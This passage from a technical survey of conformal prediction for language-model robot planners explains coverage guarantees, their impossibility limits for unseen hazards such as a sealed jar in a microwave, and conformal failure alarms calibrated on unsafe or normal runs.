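Because the action was arbitrary, the conclusion holds for every candidate. With five options, the average prediction set contains at least 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 of them, so the robot almost always asks for help. A planner that ignored the scene and returned all five options 85% of the time and none otherwise would do as well. The result holds for easy and difficult distributions alike, because the method must also work in a second world that its data cannot rule out.

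Text descriptions built from a short list of objects do repeat, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A similar calculation applies to an exact scenario with a probability of 0.25%, which is missing from the calibration set 36.7% of the time. If a planner is guaranteed to miss the correct action in that scenario at most 15% of the time, it can miss it in at most 0.15/0.367, or 41%, of the cases where the calibration data lack the scenario. Because the data in those cases are the same whichever action is correct, each candidate action must be in the prediction set at least 59% of the time.

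A method can avoid these results by assuming something about P, usually smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with this assumption using a curve that spikes sharply between two data points, where no data would reveal the spike. A closed lid is like that spike, because the scene hardly changes while the correct action changes completely.

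In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with coverage of at least 1 − ε in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share r of the total. A crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at an error level of ε × r. Even if all the errors fall on one such group, they amount to at most ε of it. For ε = 0.15 and r = 0.005, the planner would need 99.925% coverage. This requires at least 1,333 calibration scenarios, and with fewer the robot would always ask for help.

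Barber and colleagues proved that no method for numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, can do substantially better than this crude approach if it has to protect every possible group under every distribution. The developer therefore has to choose which groups to protect.

### Separate thresholds for named groups

Once the groups are fixed, the developer sorts the calibration scenarios into them and computes a separate threshold for each group. The planner then uses the threshold for the new scenario's group. Scenarios within a group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least 1 − ε in each group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

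Vovk points out that the error level can also differ between groups. A developer could accept a 15% error rate when the robot sorts toys but only 1% when it heats food.

Separate thresholds require more data because the minimum size of the calibration set applies to each group. For an error level of 15%, each group needs at least 6 examples. If a hazard makes up 0.5% of scenarios, the team needs about 1,200 scenarios on average to collect six examples of it. Even for larger groups, a separate threshold makes coverage less consistent. The "unsafe" type in KnowNo's kitchen test accounts for about 57 of the 400 calibration scenarios. A separate threshold for this type would guarantee 85% coverage on average, but the standard deviation of long-run coverage across calibration sets would be about 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.8.

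If the developer creates a group for sealed containers and the calibration set has none, the group's threshold is infinite. The robot then asks for help whenever it recognises a sealed container, which is safe if the person pays attention. This protection depends on the developer having named the group in advance. A scenario with a hazard that nobody named falls into a broader group, whose threshold was computed from scenarios without that hazard.

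Groups can overlap, since a scene may involve both glass and heat. Barber and colleagues use the highest threshold among all the groups an input belongs to. They show that the resulting predictions stay reasonably precise only if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of examples in the smallest group. In a calibration set of 400 examples, a group that makes up 0.5% of the data has about two.

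A developer can also define groups by the correct answer. In KnowNo, a useful group would be the scenarios where none of the model's own options is correct, so the right answer is the fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the calibration set contains at least six of these scenarios, a separate threshold would guarantee that the prediction set includes the fifth option in at least 85% of such scenarios. With fewer than six, every prediction set would include the fifth option. The 85% would again be an average over all the ways the model's list can fail.

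### Weighting errors by their harm

Ordinary coverage counts a burst jar and a misplaced sponge as one error each. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the count with a loss, a number that can be larger for worse outcomes. Its guarantee limits the average loss instead of the share of misses.

For a planner, a miss could have a loss of 1 in an ordinary scenario and 100 in one where the mistake could injure someone. With B as the largest possible loss, the developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

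(total loss on the calibration scenarios + B) / (N + 1) ≤ target.

The new scenario's loss is still unknown, so the formula sets it to the worst possible value, B. If every miss has a loss of 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

With B = 100 and N = 400, the term B/(N + 1) is already about 0.25, so no threshold can meet a target of 0.15. The procedure then uses its most cautious setting, in which the robot always asks. Avoiding this fallback takes at least 666 calibration scenarios. With 2,000, the total calibration loss may be at most 200, which allows two severe misses and no others, or 200 ordinary ones.

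This does help with rare severe harm. Each severe miss has a loss of 100, so an average loss of at most 0.15 means that severe misses happen in at most 0.15% of all scenarios. For a jar with a share of 0.5%, the miss rate is then at most 30%, whereas the ordinary guarantee allows 100%. The limit applies whether or not a jar appeared during calibration, and the planner does not have to recognise the jar as dangerous. But the limit holds only if the loss never exceeds B, even for hazards that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't help with a rarer hazard whose share is 0.1%, because the limit on the miss rate is then 150%.

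The guarantee still holds only on average. In one test on images of gut polyps, the procedure aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average and missed 9.87%. A method could meet the same target by missing one polyp in ten entirely and finding all the others.

The loss must also never increase as the planner becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy this condition because enlarging the set can add the correct action but never remove it. Liang and colleagues measured whether the set contains an unsafe option, and this loss violates the condition because larger sets are more likely to contain one. When the condition fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B. One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This is useless for unsafe options because the largest set contains every candidate, including the unsafe one.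 *Conformal Risk Control* therefore recommends the repair only for losses that nearly satisfy the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a requirement that the chosen threshold be stable when the data change slightly.

### Estimating what the sample missed

A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate to predict how often the robot will meet a kind of hazard that its calibration set lacks, which separate thresholds and weighted losses don't measure. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they trap is to belong to a new species. The estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is named after him and Alan Turing.

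In a list of N + 1 exchangeable scenarios, the last one is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once in the list. Each scenario is equally likely to be last, so the probability of a new kind equals the expected fraction of scenarios in the list whose kind appears only once. The first N scenarios give a good approximation of that fraction.

Suppose the team labels each of its 400 calibration scenarios by the kind of hazard it contains, counting "no hazard" as a single kind, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimate is then 12/400, so about 3% of future scenarios would contain a kind of hazard missing from the calibration set. A robot doing ten tasks a day would encounter about 110 such scenarios a year.

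### A placeholder for unseen kinds

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, build this estimate into conformal prediction. They consider problems where a new example may belong to a class that is missing from the data, as when a face recognition system sees a stranger. If the developer lists only the classes in the data, the prediction set can never contain a new one. Xie and colleagues prove that coverage then satisfies

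1 − ε − p_new ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − p_new,

where p_new is the probability that the next example belongs to a new class. The shortfall is at most p_new, and the target becomes unreachable once p_new exceeds ε.

One example is the Dirichlet process, a standard model in which new classes never stop appearing. After n examples, the next one belongs to a new class with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new classes arise. With θ = 100 and n = 100, this probability is one half, so coverage is at most 50%, although the user asked for 90%. With 900 examples the probability falls to 10%, but it never reaches zero.

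Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee with a placeholder that stands for "some class not in the data", which they call a joker. The prediction set may contain known classes, the placeholder, or both. To decide when to leave the placeholder out, they reserve part of the error level for new classes and compare it with

(number of classes seen once + 1) / (N + 1).

If this number is at most the reserved part, the planner can omit the placeholder. This follows from the counting argument in the previous section. When the new example belongs to a new class, the formula gives exactly the share of examples in the full list of N + 1 whose class appears only once. If that share is at most 1%, for example, the probability that the last example is one of them is at most 1%.

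For the 12 kinds of hazard in 400 scenarios, the formula gives 13/401, or 3.2%. A developer with a total error level of 15% could reserve 4% for new kinds and leave the placeholder out of every set. The guarantee would hold only because it counts every new kind of hazard as a permitted error. If the developer reserved 1% instead, the placeholder would be in every set and the robot would have to ask for help all the time.

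Xie and colleagues avoid this choice by also using the input. They train a model to measure how familiar an example looks, and count only the one-time examples that look at least as familiar as the new one. If the new scene looks more familiar than all 12, the result is 1/401, or 0.25%, and a planner with 1% in reserve can drop the placeholder. It can also do so if up to three of the 12 look at least as familiar as the new scene. The guarantee holds even if the familiarity measure is poor, but a poor measure leads to needless placeholders. The full method also reserves part of the error level for a second test, which lets a set contain only the placeholder when the evidence for a new class is strong.

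In simulations with 2,000 examples and a target coverage of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target as new classes became more common, while the method with the placeholder stayed at or above it. The results were similar for photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80%, where the ordinary method fell short when the sample was small. In these experiments, Xie and colleagues used the data to choose how to divide the error level between the parts of the method. They acknowledge that this can invalidate the proof, although coverage held in their tests.

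The theorem applies differently to KnowNo's fifth option than to the placeholder, though the two look similar. A KnowNo scenario always has five labels, one of which is correct, so no scenario can have a new label, p_new is zero, and the ordinary guarantee needs no correction. However, an overconfident model can drop the fifth option. The simple version of the placeholder avoids this problem because it depends only on how many kinds occurred once. The version that measures familiarity is more vulnerable, because a jar of soup on a counter can look like any other soup.

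To use the placeholder, a planner would need calibration scenarios labelled by kind of hazard as well as by correct action. The developer could then estimate how often new kinds occur, and the robot could flag a scene that may contain one. The flag does not identify the hazard, so a person who sees it still has to notice the lid. It also does not indicate severity, and a new kind could be a chipped plate or a jar about to burst. The flag's guarantee is also an average. If new kinds appear in 3% of scenarios and the developer allows 1% of scenarios to contain one without a flag, a third of the scenarios with new kinds may go unflagged, and these could be the most dangerous ones.

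The 3% estimate is uncertain. When there are many rare kinds, the number seen exactly once varies between samples by roughly its square root, here about 3.5, so the estimate has a standard error of almost one percentage point. The estimate can also be zero when a hazard is missing from the sample. If the sealed jar is the only rare hazard and has a share of 0.25%, this happens in 37% of samples of 400.

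The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides hazards into kinds. Suppose a glass jar and a plastic tub are each seen once with the lid on. If the team treats them as separate kinds, each kind has been seen only once, and together they add half a percentage point to the estimate. If the team labels both "sealed container", that single kind has been seen twice and adds nothing.

Even with a perfect estimate of the total share of unseen hazards, the team could not tell how many kinds there are. A share of 3% could consist of 12 hazards that each occur in 0.25% of scenarios, or of 30,000 that each occur in one scenario in a million. In the second case, labeling thousands more scenarios would hardly reduce the share.

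The estimate also covers only the kinds of hazard that P can produce. A hazard with zero probability under P never appears, so it adds nothing to the count, however many scenarios the team collects.

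## Hazards the calibration process could not produce or record

Suppose a program draws the 400 calibration scenarios from KnowNo's list of 18 kitchen objects, and the robot then works in a home where people keep soup in sealed jars. The jars are an unsupported hazard, so the rank argument doesn't apply to scenes that contain one, and the correct action's score could rank last in every such scene.

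The placeholder for new kinds of hazard doesn't fill this gap. Xie and colleagues assume that all the data come from one process and treat outliers from a different distribution as a separate problem.

### Two worlds with the same calibration data

A better method cannot restore the guarantee from the same data. Two possible worlds can share P and the correct actions for everything P can produce, and differ only in what the robot should do with the jar. In the airtight world, the robot should take the lid off before heating the soup. In the vented world, the lid looks the same but lets steam escape, and the robot should leave it on during heating because the user wants to prevent splashes.

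1. P never produces a jar, so 400 calibration scenarios from the airtight world have exactly the same distribution as 400 from the vented world.
2. The jar also looks the same in both worlds. The planner therefore returns any given prediction set with the same probability in both, even if it uses random numbers.
3. If the planner guarantees 85% coverage for the jar in the airtight world, its set must contain "take the lid off" at least 85% of the time there, and so in the vented world too.
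4. If it also guarantees 85% coverage in the vented world, its set must contain "put the jar in the microwave" at least 85% of the time in both worlds.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other candidate action, because for each one we can imagine a world where it is correct.

With K candidate actions, the prediction set for the jar must therefore contain at least K(1 − ε) of them on average, which is again 4.25 for five options and ε = 0.15. Since a set can't contain more than five, it can contain a single action in at most Kε/(K − 1) of these scenes, or 18.75%. The robot must ask for help in at least 81% of them. A planner at this limit shows all five options 81.25% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

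The airtight and vented worlds produce the same calibration data, so the team can't use that data to tell them apart, whether it collects 400 scenarios or 400 million. In the proof about coverage in every scenario, the second world produced the special scene once in a million draws, so enough data could eventually have revealed it.

### Why the limit applies to every distribution-free method

The argument applies to any rule that turns calibration data and a new scene into a set of actions, as long as its coverage guarantee assumes nothing about the correct action outside the support of P. Conformal prediction is one of these methods, which statisticians call distribution-free. Replacing it with another would not help, because the argument does not depend on scores, thresholds or ranks.

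Related results show that guarantees can fail even under more favourable conditions. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) study the case where labelled data from P and unlabelled inputs from Q are both available. For a robot, the unlabelled inputs could be photographs of the new homes without the correct actions. They assume covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and correct answer stays the same. In their application, they predict HIV risk in peri-urban South African communities from outcomes recorded in urban and rural ones.

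Even under these conditions, a method that guarantees coverage for every such shift must include almost every possible answer in its set most of the time. If the user accepts a 15% error rate and a 1% chance of a misleading sample, each answer must be in the set for at least 84% of the new inputs on average. The lemma concerns numerical answers, but Qiu and colleagues say a similar result holds for discrete ones, such as a robot's candidate actions.

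*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) reaches the same conclusion when neither the shift in the inputs nor the way the answer depends on the input is known. Both proofs use a 2020 theorem by the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters. It shows that, without further assumptions, there is no useful test of whether the answer still depends on where the data came from once the input is known. A valid prediction set would provide such a test.

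Both papers then give a weaker guarantee, which becomes accurate only as the sample grows. That compromise is sensible when P covers the inputs that matter, but it doesn't help with the jar, because a sample of any size would leave the two worlds indistinguishable. Methods that correct for a known shift avoid the problem by assuming that Q produces nothing outside the support of P.

### The effect on overall coverage

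Most of the robot's tasks may still resemble the calibration data. Let π be the share of deployment scenarios that contain an unsupported hazard, and suppose that the others come from P. Then

overall coverage = (1 − π) × coverage without the hazard + π × coverage with the hazard.

Coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε in scenarios without the hazard. In scenarios with the hazard, coverage can be zero, because the model may assign the correct action too little confidence to ever pass the threshold. If a fraction π of scenarios contain the hazard, the guaranteed overall coverage is therefore (1 − π)(1 − ε).

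Suppose a robot with an 85% target does ten tasks a day, and one task in fifty involves a sealed jar. Its guaranteed coverage is 0.98 × 0.85, or 83.3%. Over a year, 73 of its 3,650 tasks involve the jar. The guarantee allows the robot to fail about 537 of the other 3,577 tasks and all 73 tasks with the jar.

The overall success rate is therefore a poor way to detect the problem. With 200 test trials, its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 1.7 points could easily go unnoticed.

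A rare hazard that P can produce may also have a miss rate of 100%, but its misses count towards the permitted 15%, while misses on an unsupported hazard are added on top. If the developer knew that π was at most 2%, a stricter threshold with 86.7% coverage on ordinary scenarios would bring the overall guarantee back to 85%, but guaranteed coverage for the jar would still be zero.

### Hazards that the labels miss

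Suppose sealed jars do appear in the calibration scenes and the robot works in homes of the same kind. Exchangeability holds, so the theorem applies, but it guarantees coverage only of the recorded label. If the labeller overlooked the lid and marked "put the jar in the microwave" as correct, a prediction set that contains this dangerous action counts as a success.

Let m be the share of scenarios with a wrong label. The set can lack the truly correct action only if it lacks the labelled action or the label is wrong, so coverage of the truly correct action is at least 1 − ε − m. With an 85% target and 3% wrong labels, this lower bound is 82%, and all the lost coverage can again come from scenarios with the jar.

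Wrong labels also count against good models. A model that accounts for the danger assigns low confidence to the labelled action, which can raise the threshold and lead to more questions. A model that doesn't account for the lid fits the wrong labels better, so a developer who compares the two by how rarely they ask for help could choose it. Testing on scenarios labelled by the same people would not reveal the mistake, because they would have marked the dangerous action as correct there too.

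One recent dataset gives an idea of how often labellers disagree about whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. To check the labels in *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) chose an action for each of 123 household safety instructions before seeing the intended answer, and agreed with it in 119 cases. The four disagreements, about 3%, were not necessarily labelling errors, and Derner kept the original labels after reviewing them.

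High agreement doesn't rule out overlooked hazards. The labels for these instructions followed three written household safety rules. Two people who apply the same rules can agree on every instruction and both miss a danger that the rules don't mention.

### Hazards that the input leaves out

Correct labels are not enough if the planner's input omits the detail that distinguishes a safe scene from a dangerous one. Suppose the object detector outputs "soup" for both an open bowl of soup and a sealed jar of it. A labeller in the kitchen sees the lid and marks the right action each time, but the planner receives identical text for both scenes and cannot tell them apart.

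Even a perfectly calibrated model would fail here. If 5% of soup requests involve a sealed jar, it assigns 0.95 confidence to heating the soup directly and 0.05 to removing a lid first. With the cut-off of 0.38 from the example with 19 calibration scenarios, the prediction set contains only the first action, and the robot heats every sealed jar without asking. The coverage guarantee still holds because these failures fit within the permitted error. To avoid heating sealed jars, the planner would have to ask about every soup request, including those without a jar.

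Better reasoning cannot recover information that never reached the model, but the developer can add that information to the input. If the input has a field for closed lids and the detector fills it in reliably, the planner can tell the two scenes apart.

Recent planners still rely on short descriptions of the surroundings. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) adds a risk check before a household robot plans its route. A language model reads the instruction and a short text summary of a map, which records each object's type, position and selected properties. The model then scores whether the instruction is ambiguous, mentions something that doesn't exist, or contradicts the map. An instruction that names the only jar in the kitchen should score low on all three, whether or not the jar has a lid. Sobczak and colleagues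 designed the check for mismatches between instructions and the map, and say their benchmark, TRUST-NAV, does not focus on physical danger.

### Asking about anything new

One apparent way around the two-worlds argument is for the robot to ask for help whenever a scene lies outside the support of P and use the normal threshold everywhere else. If it recognised all such scenes and the person always chose correctly, coverage in the earlier example would be 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02, or 85.3%, which is above the target again.

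This works when only a few inputs are possible. Each input can then be a group with its own threshold, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, and the robot asks about every input missing from the calibration set.

But the number of possible inputs grows quickly. If every scenario combined three of KnowNo's 18 objects with one of its seven instruction types, there would be 5,712 combinations. A calibration set of 400 scenarios could include at most 7% of them, so the robot would ask for help with at least 93%. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so with them it would ask almost every time.

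To ask for help less often, the planner has to treat some different scenes as equivalent, for example by ignoring the position of a bowl or the colour of the counter. This assumes those differences don't matter, and the calibration data can't confirm that for objects they don't contain. A measure of visual similarity may flag a new tablecloth but miss a lid on a jar. A novelty alarm can still be useful, but its guarantee covers its own error rate, not whether the planner chooses the correct action for the jar.

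### What a pretrained model already knows

A serious objection to the two-worlds argument is that it treats the planner's language model as fixed across both worlds. The model's training text includes a great deal about kitchens. If sealed jars were harmless in the microwave, that text would be different, and so would the model. The training data may therefore contain the information that the calibration data lack.

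This is why a capable planner may well take the lid off. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence in that action passes the threshold, so developers have to measure how often it does.

Derner provides some recent evidence on how planners behave in unfamiliar settings. Derner calibrated several decision rules on 432 household instructions, then tested them unchanged on other household instructions and in two new settings, an assembly cell with a robot arm and indoor delivery by robot. The tests used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. One rule adapted KnowNo's conformal method. The model classified each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the rule used each category's share of the ten answers as the confidence in that category.

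The conformal rule executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model configurations. It also performed better in the new settings than in the household tests. Derner measured performance as an average penalty per instruction, with a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking an unnecessary question about a clear one. The rule's average penalty was 0.053 in the new settings and 0.399 in the household tests. Derner notes that the conformal guarantee does not hold after a change of domain, so it does not cover the better results in the new settings.

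Calibration probably did little to prevent unsafe actions. Without any decision rule, the language models executed only 3 unsafe instructions in 852 initial decisions. The input included each setting's safety rules, and each unsafe instruction in the new settings broke one of them. The models therefore had to match an instruction to a written rule, which is a different task from recognising an unlisted danger, such as pressure building up in a jar. Derner also tested the rules on TRUST-NAV, but that benchmark contains no unsafe instructions.

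All ten sampled answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model configuration. A category that receives none of the ten answers has a nonconformity score of 1, so any threshold below 1 excludes it. With such a threshold, if all ten answers call an instruction to heat the sealed jar "clear", the robot heats the jar without asking. A threshold of 1 would avoid this only by including every category for every instruction.

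Small differences in the calibration data can also decide whether a robot acts at all. Another of Derner's rules used the same ten answers but estimated from the calibration data how much doubt should remain when all ten agree. For two of the six configurations, this estimate was so high that the robot never executed a clear instruction. When Derner repeated the fit for one of these on resampled calibration data, the estimate was too high in only 51% of the repetitions, so whether the robot acted depended on which calibration examples were drawn, even without unfamiliar situations.

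Wang and colleagues' planner likewise kept its coverage with unfamiliar objects, but those objects posed no new danger. A more direct test would remove one kind of hazard from both the calibration data and the written rules and record how often the correct action still passes the threshold. A good result would be useful evidence about that hazard, but guaranteeing coverage for other hazards would require testing a random sample of the hazards the robot will meet, which again assumes exchangeability.

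### Adding real or synthetic data

Scenarios from a new source could help with the jar, but more scenarios from the same program would not. If the team adds jars and lids to the program's list, sealed jars become part of P, and the developer can give them a separate threshold.

Each such addition can narrow the gap. Suppose unsupported hazards occur in 3% of deployment scenarios, so that an 85% target guarantees only about 82.5% coverage. If the team adds hazards that account for two thirds of these scenarios, in the same proportions as in deployment, the guarantee rises to about 84%. The remaining 1% of scenarios still have no guaranteed coverage. The team can't calculate that 1% from its calibration data, because the data contain only what the new process can produce.

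Generative models can supply variations that would be expensive to collect. *When Environments Shift* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model to create data for a chosen value of a parameter that describes how the environment varies. It combines these data with a form of conformal prediction that tolerates a limited shift. In a simulator with moving obstacles, the method achieved reliable coverage in both familiar and unfamiliar environments. It needs little or no data from deployment, which is useful when the developer knows what will vary. But a generator that varies only the lighting will not produce scenes in which a jar has a lid.

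A language model asked to invent kitchen hazards can produce a much wider range of scenes and might well include heating a sealed jar, but someone must still label the scene correctly. If the same model writes the scenes and chooses the correct actions, gaps in its knowledge of hazards affect both. A model that doesn't associate sealed jars with danger may never write the scene, or may write it and mark heating the jar as correct.

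Derner used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the 200 instructions for the two new settings, then checked them without seeing the intended labels. Derner and the model agreed on 197. This suggests that a language model can write consistent test cases when given explicit safety rules, but it does not show that the model would identify hazards outside those rules.

Synthetic scenarios also change what the guarantee averages over. If half the calibration set is synthetic, an 85% target applies to the whole mixture, so all the permitted errors could fall on the real half, where the miss rate could reach 30%. Separate thresholds for real and synthetic scenarios prevent this. However, a threshold computed from synthetic jars guarantees coverage for real ones only if the two kinds of scene are exchangeable, and the team cannot check that without collecting some real jars.

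## Failure and novelty alarms, and which error rate they guarantee

A developer who cannot guarantee that the planner handles a sealed jar correctly can add an alarm that stops the robot or calls a person when something seems wrong. Such an alarm can err by staying silent in an unsafe situation or by sounding in a safe one. Conformal prediction can limit either error rate, but a single calibration limits only one, and the developer's choice of calibration examples determines which.

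| Calibration examples | Error rate limited to 5% | Error rate without a limit | A useless alarm that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe situations | Missed unsafe situations | False alarms | Sounds at random 95% of the time |
| Normal runs | False alarms | Missed unsafe situations | Sounds at random 5% of the time |

### Alarms calibrated on unsafe situations

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calibrates warning systems on recorded examples of danger. Its main application is a driver alert. A model predicts how nearby cars will move, and the safety score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, with more weight on cars in the direction of travel. A situation counts as unsafe if the true distance later falls below a chosen limit.

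This is conformal prediction with a separate threshold for one group, the unsafe situations, apart from small differences in rounding and the handling of ties. The developer takes M recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe and sets the threshold at their k-th lowest predicted safety score, where k = ⌈(M+1)(1−ε)⌉. The alarm sounds if a new situation's score is at or below the threshold. If the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the recorded unsafe ones, the probability of a miss is at most ε, by the rank argument.

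With a 5% limit on misses and 19 unsafe examples, k is 19, so the alarm sounds whenever a situation looks at least as dangerous as the safest-looking recorded unsafe example. With fewer than 19 examples, it must always sound. The method therefore needs about 1/ε unsafe examples, where ε is the limit on misses. Luo and colleagues recommend 1.5 times that many, or about 30 for a 5% limit. They also prove that with M unsafe examples, an alarm that uses only the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1+M)ε, which is 50% for nine examples and a 5% limit.

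The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. If the 19 examples are independent draws, about 38% of sets (0.95¹⁹) produce an alarm whose long-run miss rate is above 5%. To be 99% sure that a particular alarm misses at most 5% of unsafe cases, a developer needs at least 90 unsafe examples.

Luo and colleagues tested the alarm on recorded driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples. Misses stayed within the limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. In a second test, the alarm had to predict when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With a 5% limit, it missed 5% of the failures and sounded for 11% of the successful grasps. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, misses still stayed within the limit, but the alarm sounded for 90% to 95% of the successful grasps.

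Because the threshold depends only on unsafe examples, the guarantee does not change if danger is more or less common in deployment than in the data. A team can so stage dangerous scenes instead of waiting for them to happen, but the mix of dangers must match the mix in deployment. Calibrating on thirty staged scenes with a metal bowl in the microwave limits how often the alarm misses metal bowls, but the alarm may still miss every sealed jar. If jars make up a fifth of the unsafe situations in deployment, the guaranteed limit on misses rises from 5% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%.

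### Learning unsafe states from human flags

In many tasks, safety can't be measured with a formula such as the distance between two cars. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead has a person watch a robot, usually in simulation, and stop any run that becomes unsafe. The state in which the person stops the run is called an error state.

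The developer measures the distance from each error state to the nearest other error state and takes the k-th smallest of these distances as a radius. The alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within that radius of any recorded error state. Split conformal prediction would reserve some error states for calibration, but Feldman and colleagues prove that their version can use all of them both to set the radius and to compare with the robot's current state. They also reduce false alarms by accounting for the distance to the nearest safe state.

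If a share β of runs becomes unsafe and the alarm misses at most a share ε of those, then at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. In one simulation, a small drone crashed into obstacles in 52% of its flights. With an alarm that misses at most 20% of crashes, at most about 10% of all flights would end in a crash without warning.

The researchers also tested what happens when the data lack one kind of failure. They built each alarm from 25 error states, with a 5% limit. They also varied which side of the room the drone started on, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. When the data included crashes from both starting sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test flights. When all the recorded crashes came from one side, the miss rate rose steadily as more test flights started on the other.

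Acting on the alarm can cause new kinds of failure. When Feldman and colleagues forced the drone's planner to avoid the whole region near recorded errors, the crash rate fell only from 52% to 32%, because the remaining crashes clustered at obstacle corners outside that region. Leaving the planner unchanged until the alarm sounded, and then steering towards a recorded safe flight, reduced the crash rate to 14%. Until the alarm sounds, the drone behaves as it did during data collection, so its errors still resemble the recorded ones.

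As with any labels, a danger that the person overlooks, such as a sealed jar, leaves no error state in the data.

### Alarms calibrated on normal runs

Because failures are scarce and varied, many recent detectors use only successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, FAIL-Detect. It learns a score from successful runs that rises when the robot's observations or actions look unfamiliar. It then uses a separate set of successful runs to set an alarm threshold, with a conformal guarantee that limits false alarms. The threshold varies during the task because reaching for a towel and folding it produce different normal scores.

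A run contains hundreds of related readings, and an alarm at any one of them interrupts the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole runs, as do most of these detectors. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest score from each successful run and applies the usual conformal formula to these peaks. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks, and the probability of any alarm during a new successful run is at most 5%.

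The surgical robot has two cameras, each with its own threshold. If an alarm from either camera stops the robot, the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate is 10%, because each camera can contribute up to 5%.

Some detectors follow the conformal procedure only loosely. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the "+1" correction for the new run, so it describes its error level as approximate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of the successful runs used to fit the alarm, which does not by itself guarantee a 5% false alarm rate on new runs.

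In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) developed a failure detector for a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to handle cables in a data centre. They trained a world model on successful runs to predict the robot's next camera images and joint positions and to estimate its uncertainty about them. High uncertainty suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

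The researchers smoothed the uncertainty over 50 readings, took the highest value from each run, and set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm limit of 15%. They had only 14 successful runs, so they split them at random 32 times, each time using seven to set the threshold and seven to test it, and averaged the results. They used nine failed runs, in most of which the robot dropped a cable, only for testing. The alarm caught 95.1% of the failures and sounded in 12.1% of the successful runs.

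Ward and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Changes in the environment or the operator's habits, worn hardware and drifting sensors can alter what a normal run looks like. For example, a new background colour could trigger false alarms. They recommend recalibrating during long deployments or adapting the threshold during use.

### Why a limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection

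An alarm that sounds at random in 5% of runs satisfies a 5% limit on false alarms. Because it doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, it also catches 5% of new hazards. A conformal alarm can catch fewer. For example, if its score happens to be low whenever a sealed jar is present, it never sounds for jars, even though its false-alarm guarantee still holds.

Ward and colleagues' comparison shows how much depends on the score. All of the scores below used thresholds with the same 15% target.

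| Score | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 12.1% | 95.1% |
| FAIL-Detect's main score | 13.2% | 91.3% |
| World model's prediction error | 11.7% | 87.5% |
| Error in reconstructing the input | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Smoothness of movement | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| Random numbers | 44.7% | 25.7% |

Several scores exceeded the 15% limit on false alarms, which Ward and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of successful runs. The values in the right-hand column have no guaranteed minimum. Because they come from only nine failed runs of much the same type, they also give little indication of how well the detectors would do on other failures.

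Larger tests are more informative. Huang and colleagues tested a detector on 20 types of failure, including dropped rings, blood on the camera and a stray needle. It caught 95.6% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Across four training runs, it caught an average of 93.4%, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.7%. These are good results for a detector that never saw a failure during training or calibration. But they are averages over failures the researchers selected or their robots happened to produce, and the proof covers only the false-alarm rate.

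The failures in these tests also change what the cameras see or how objects move. But a jar slowly building up pressure in a microwave may look like any other container until it bursts. Even visible failures can go out of view. In one of Ward and colleagues' runs, the uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was off camera, because the sight of a robot with empty grippers was familiar.

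A situation can also be novel without being dangerous. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot that had trained only with white and grey towels had to clean up a spill with a green one. It could still succeed, so an alarm for every unfamiliar towel would interrupt the robot without preventing harm.

### What a conformal p-value certifies

A conformal p-value replaces the alarm's yes-or-no answer with a measure of how unusual a scene is:

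p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (N + 1).

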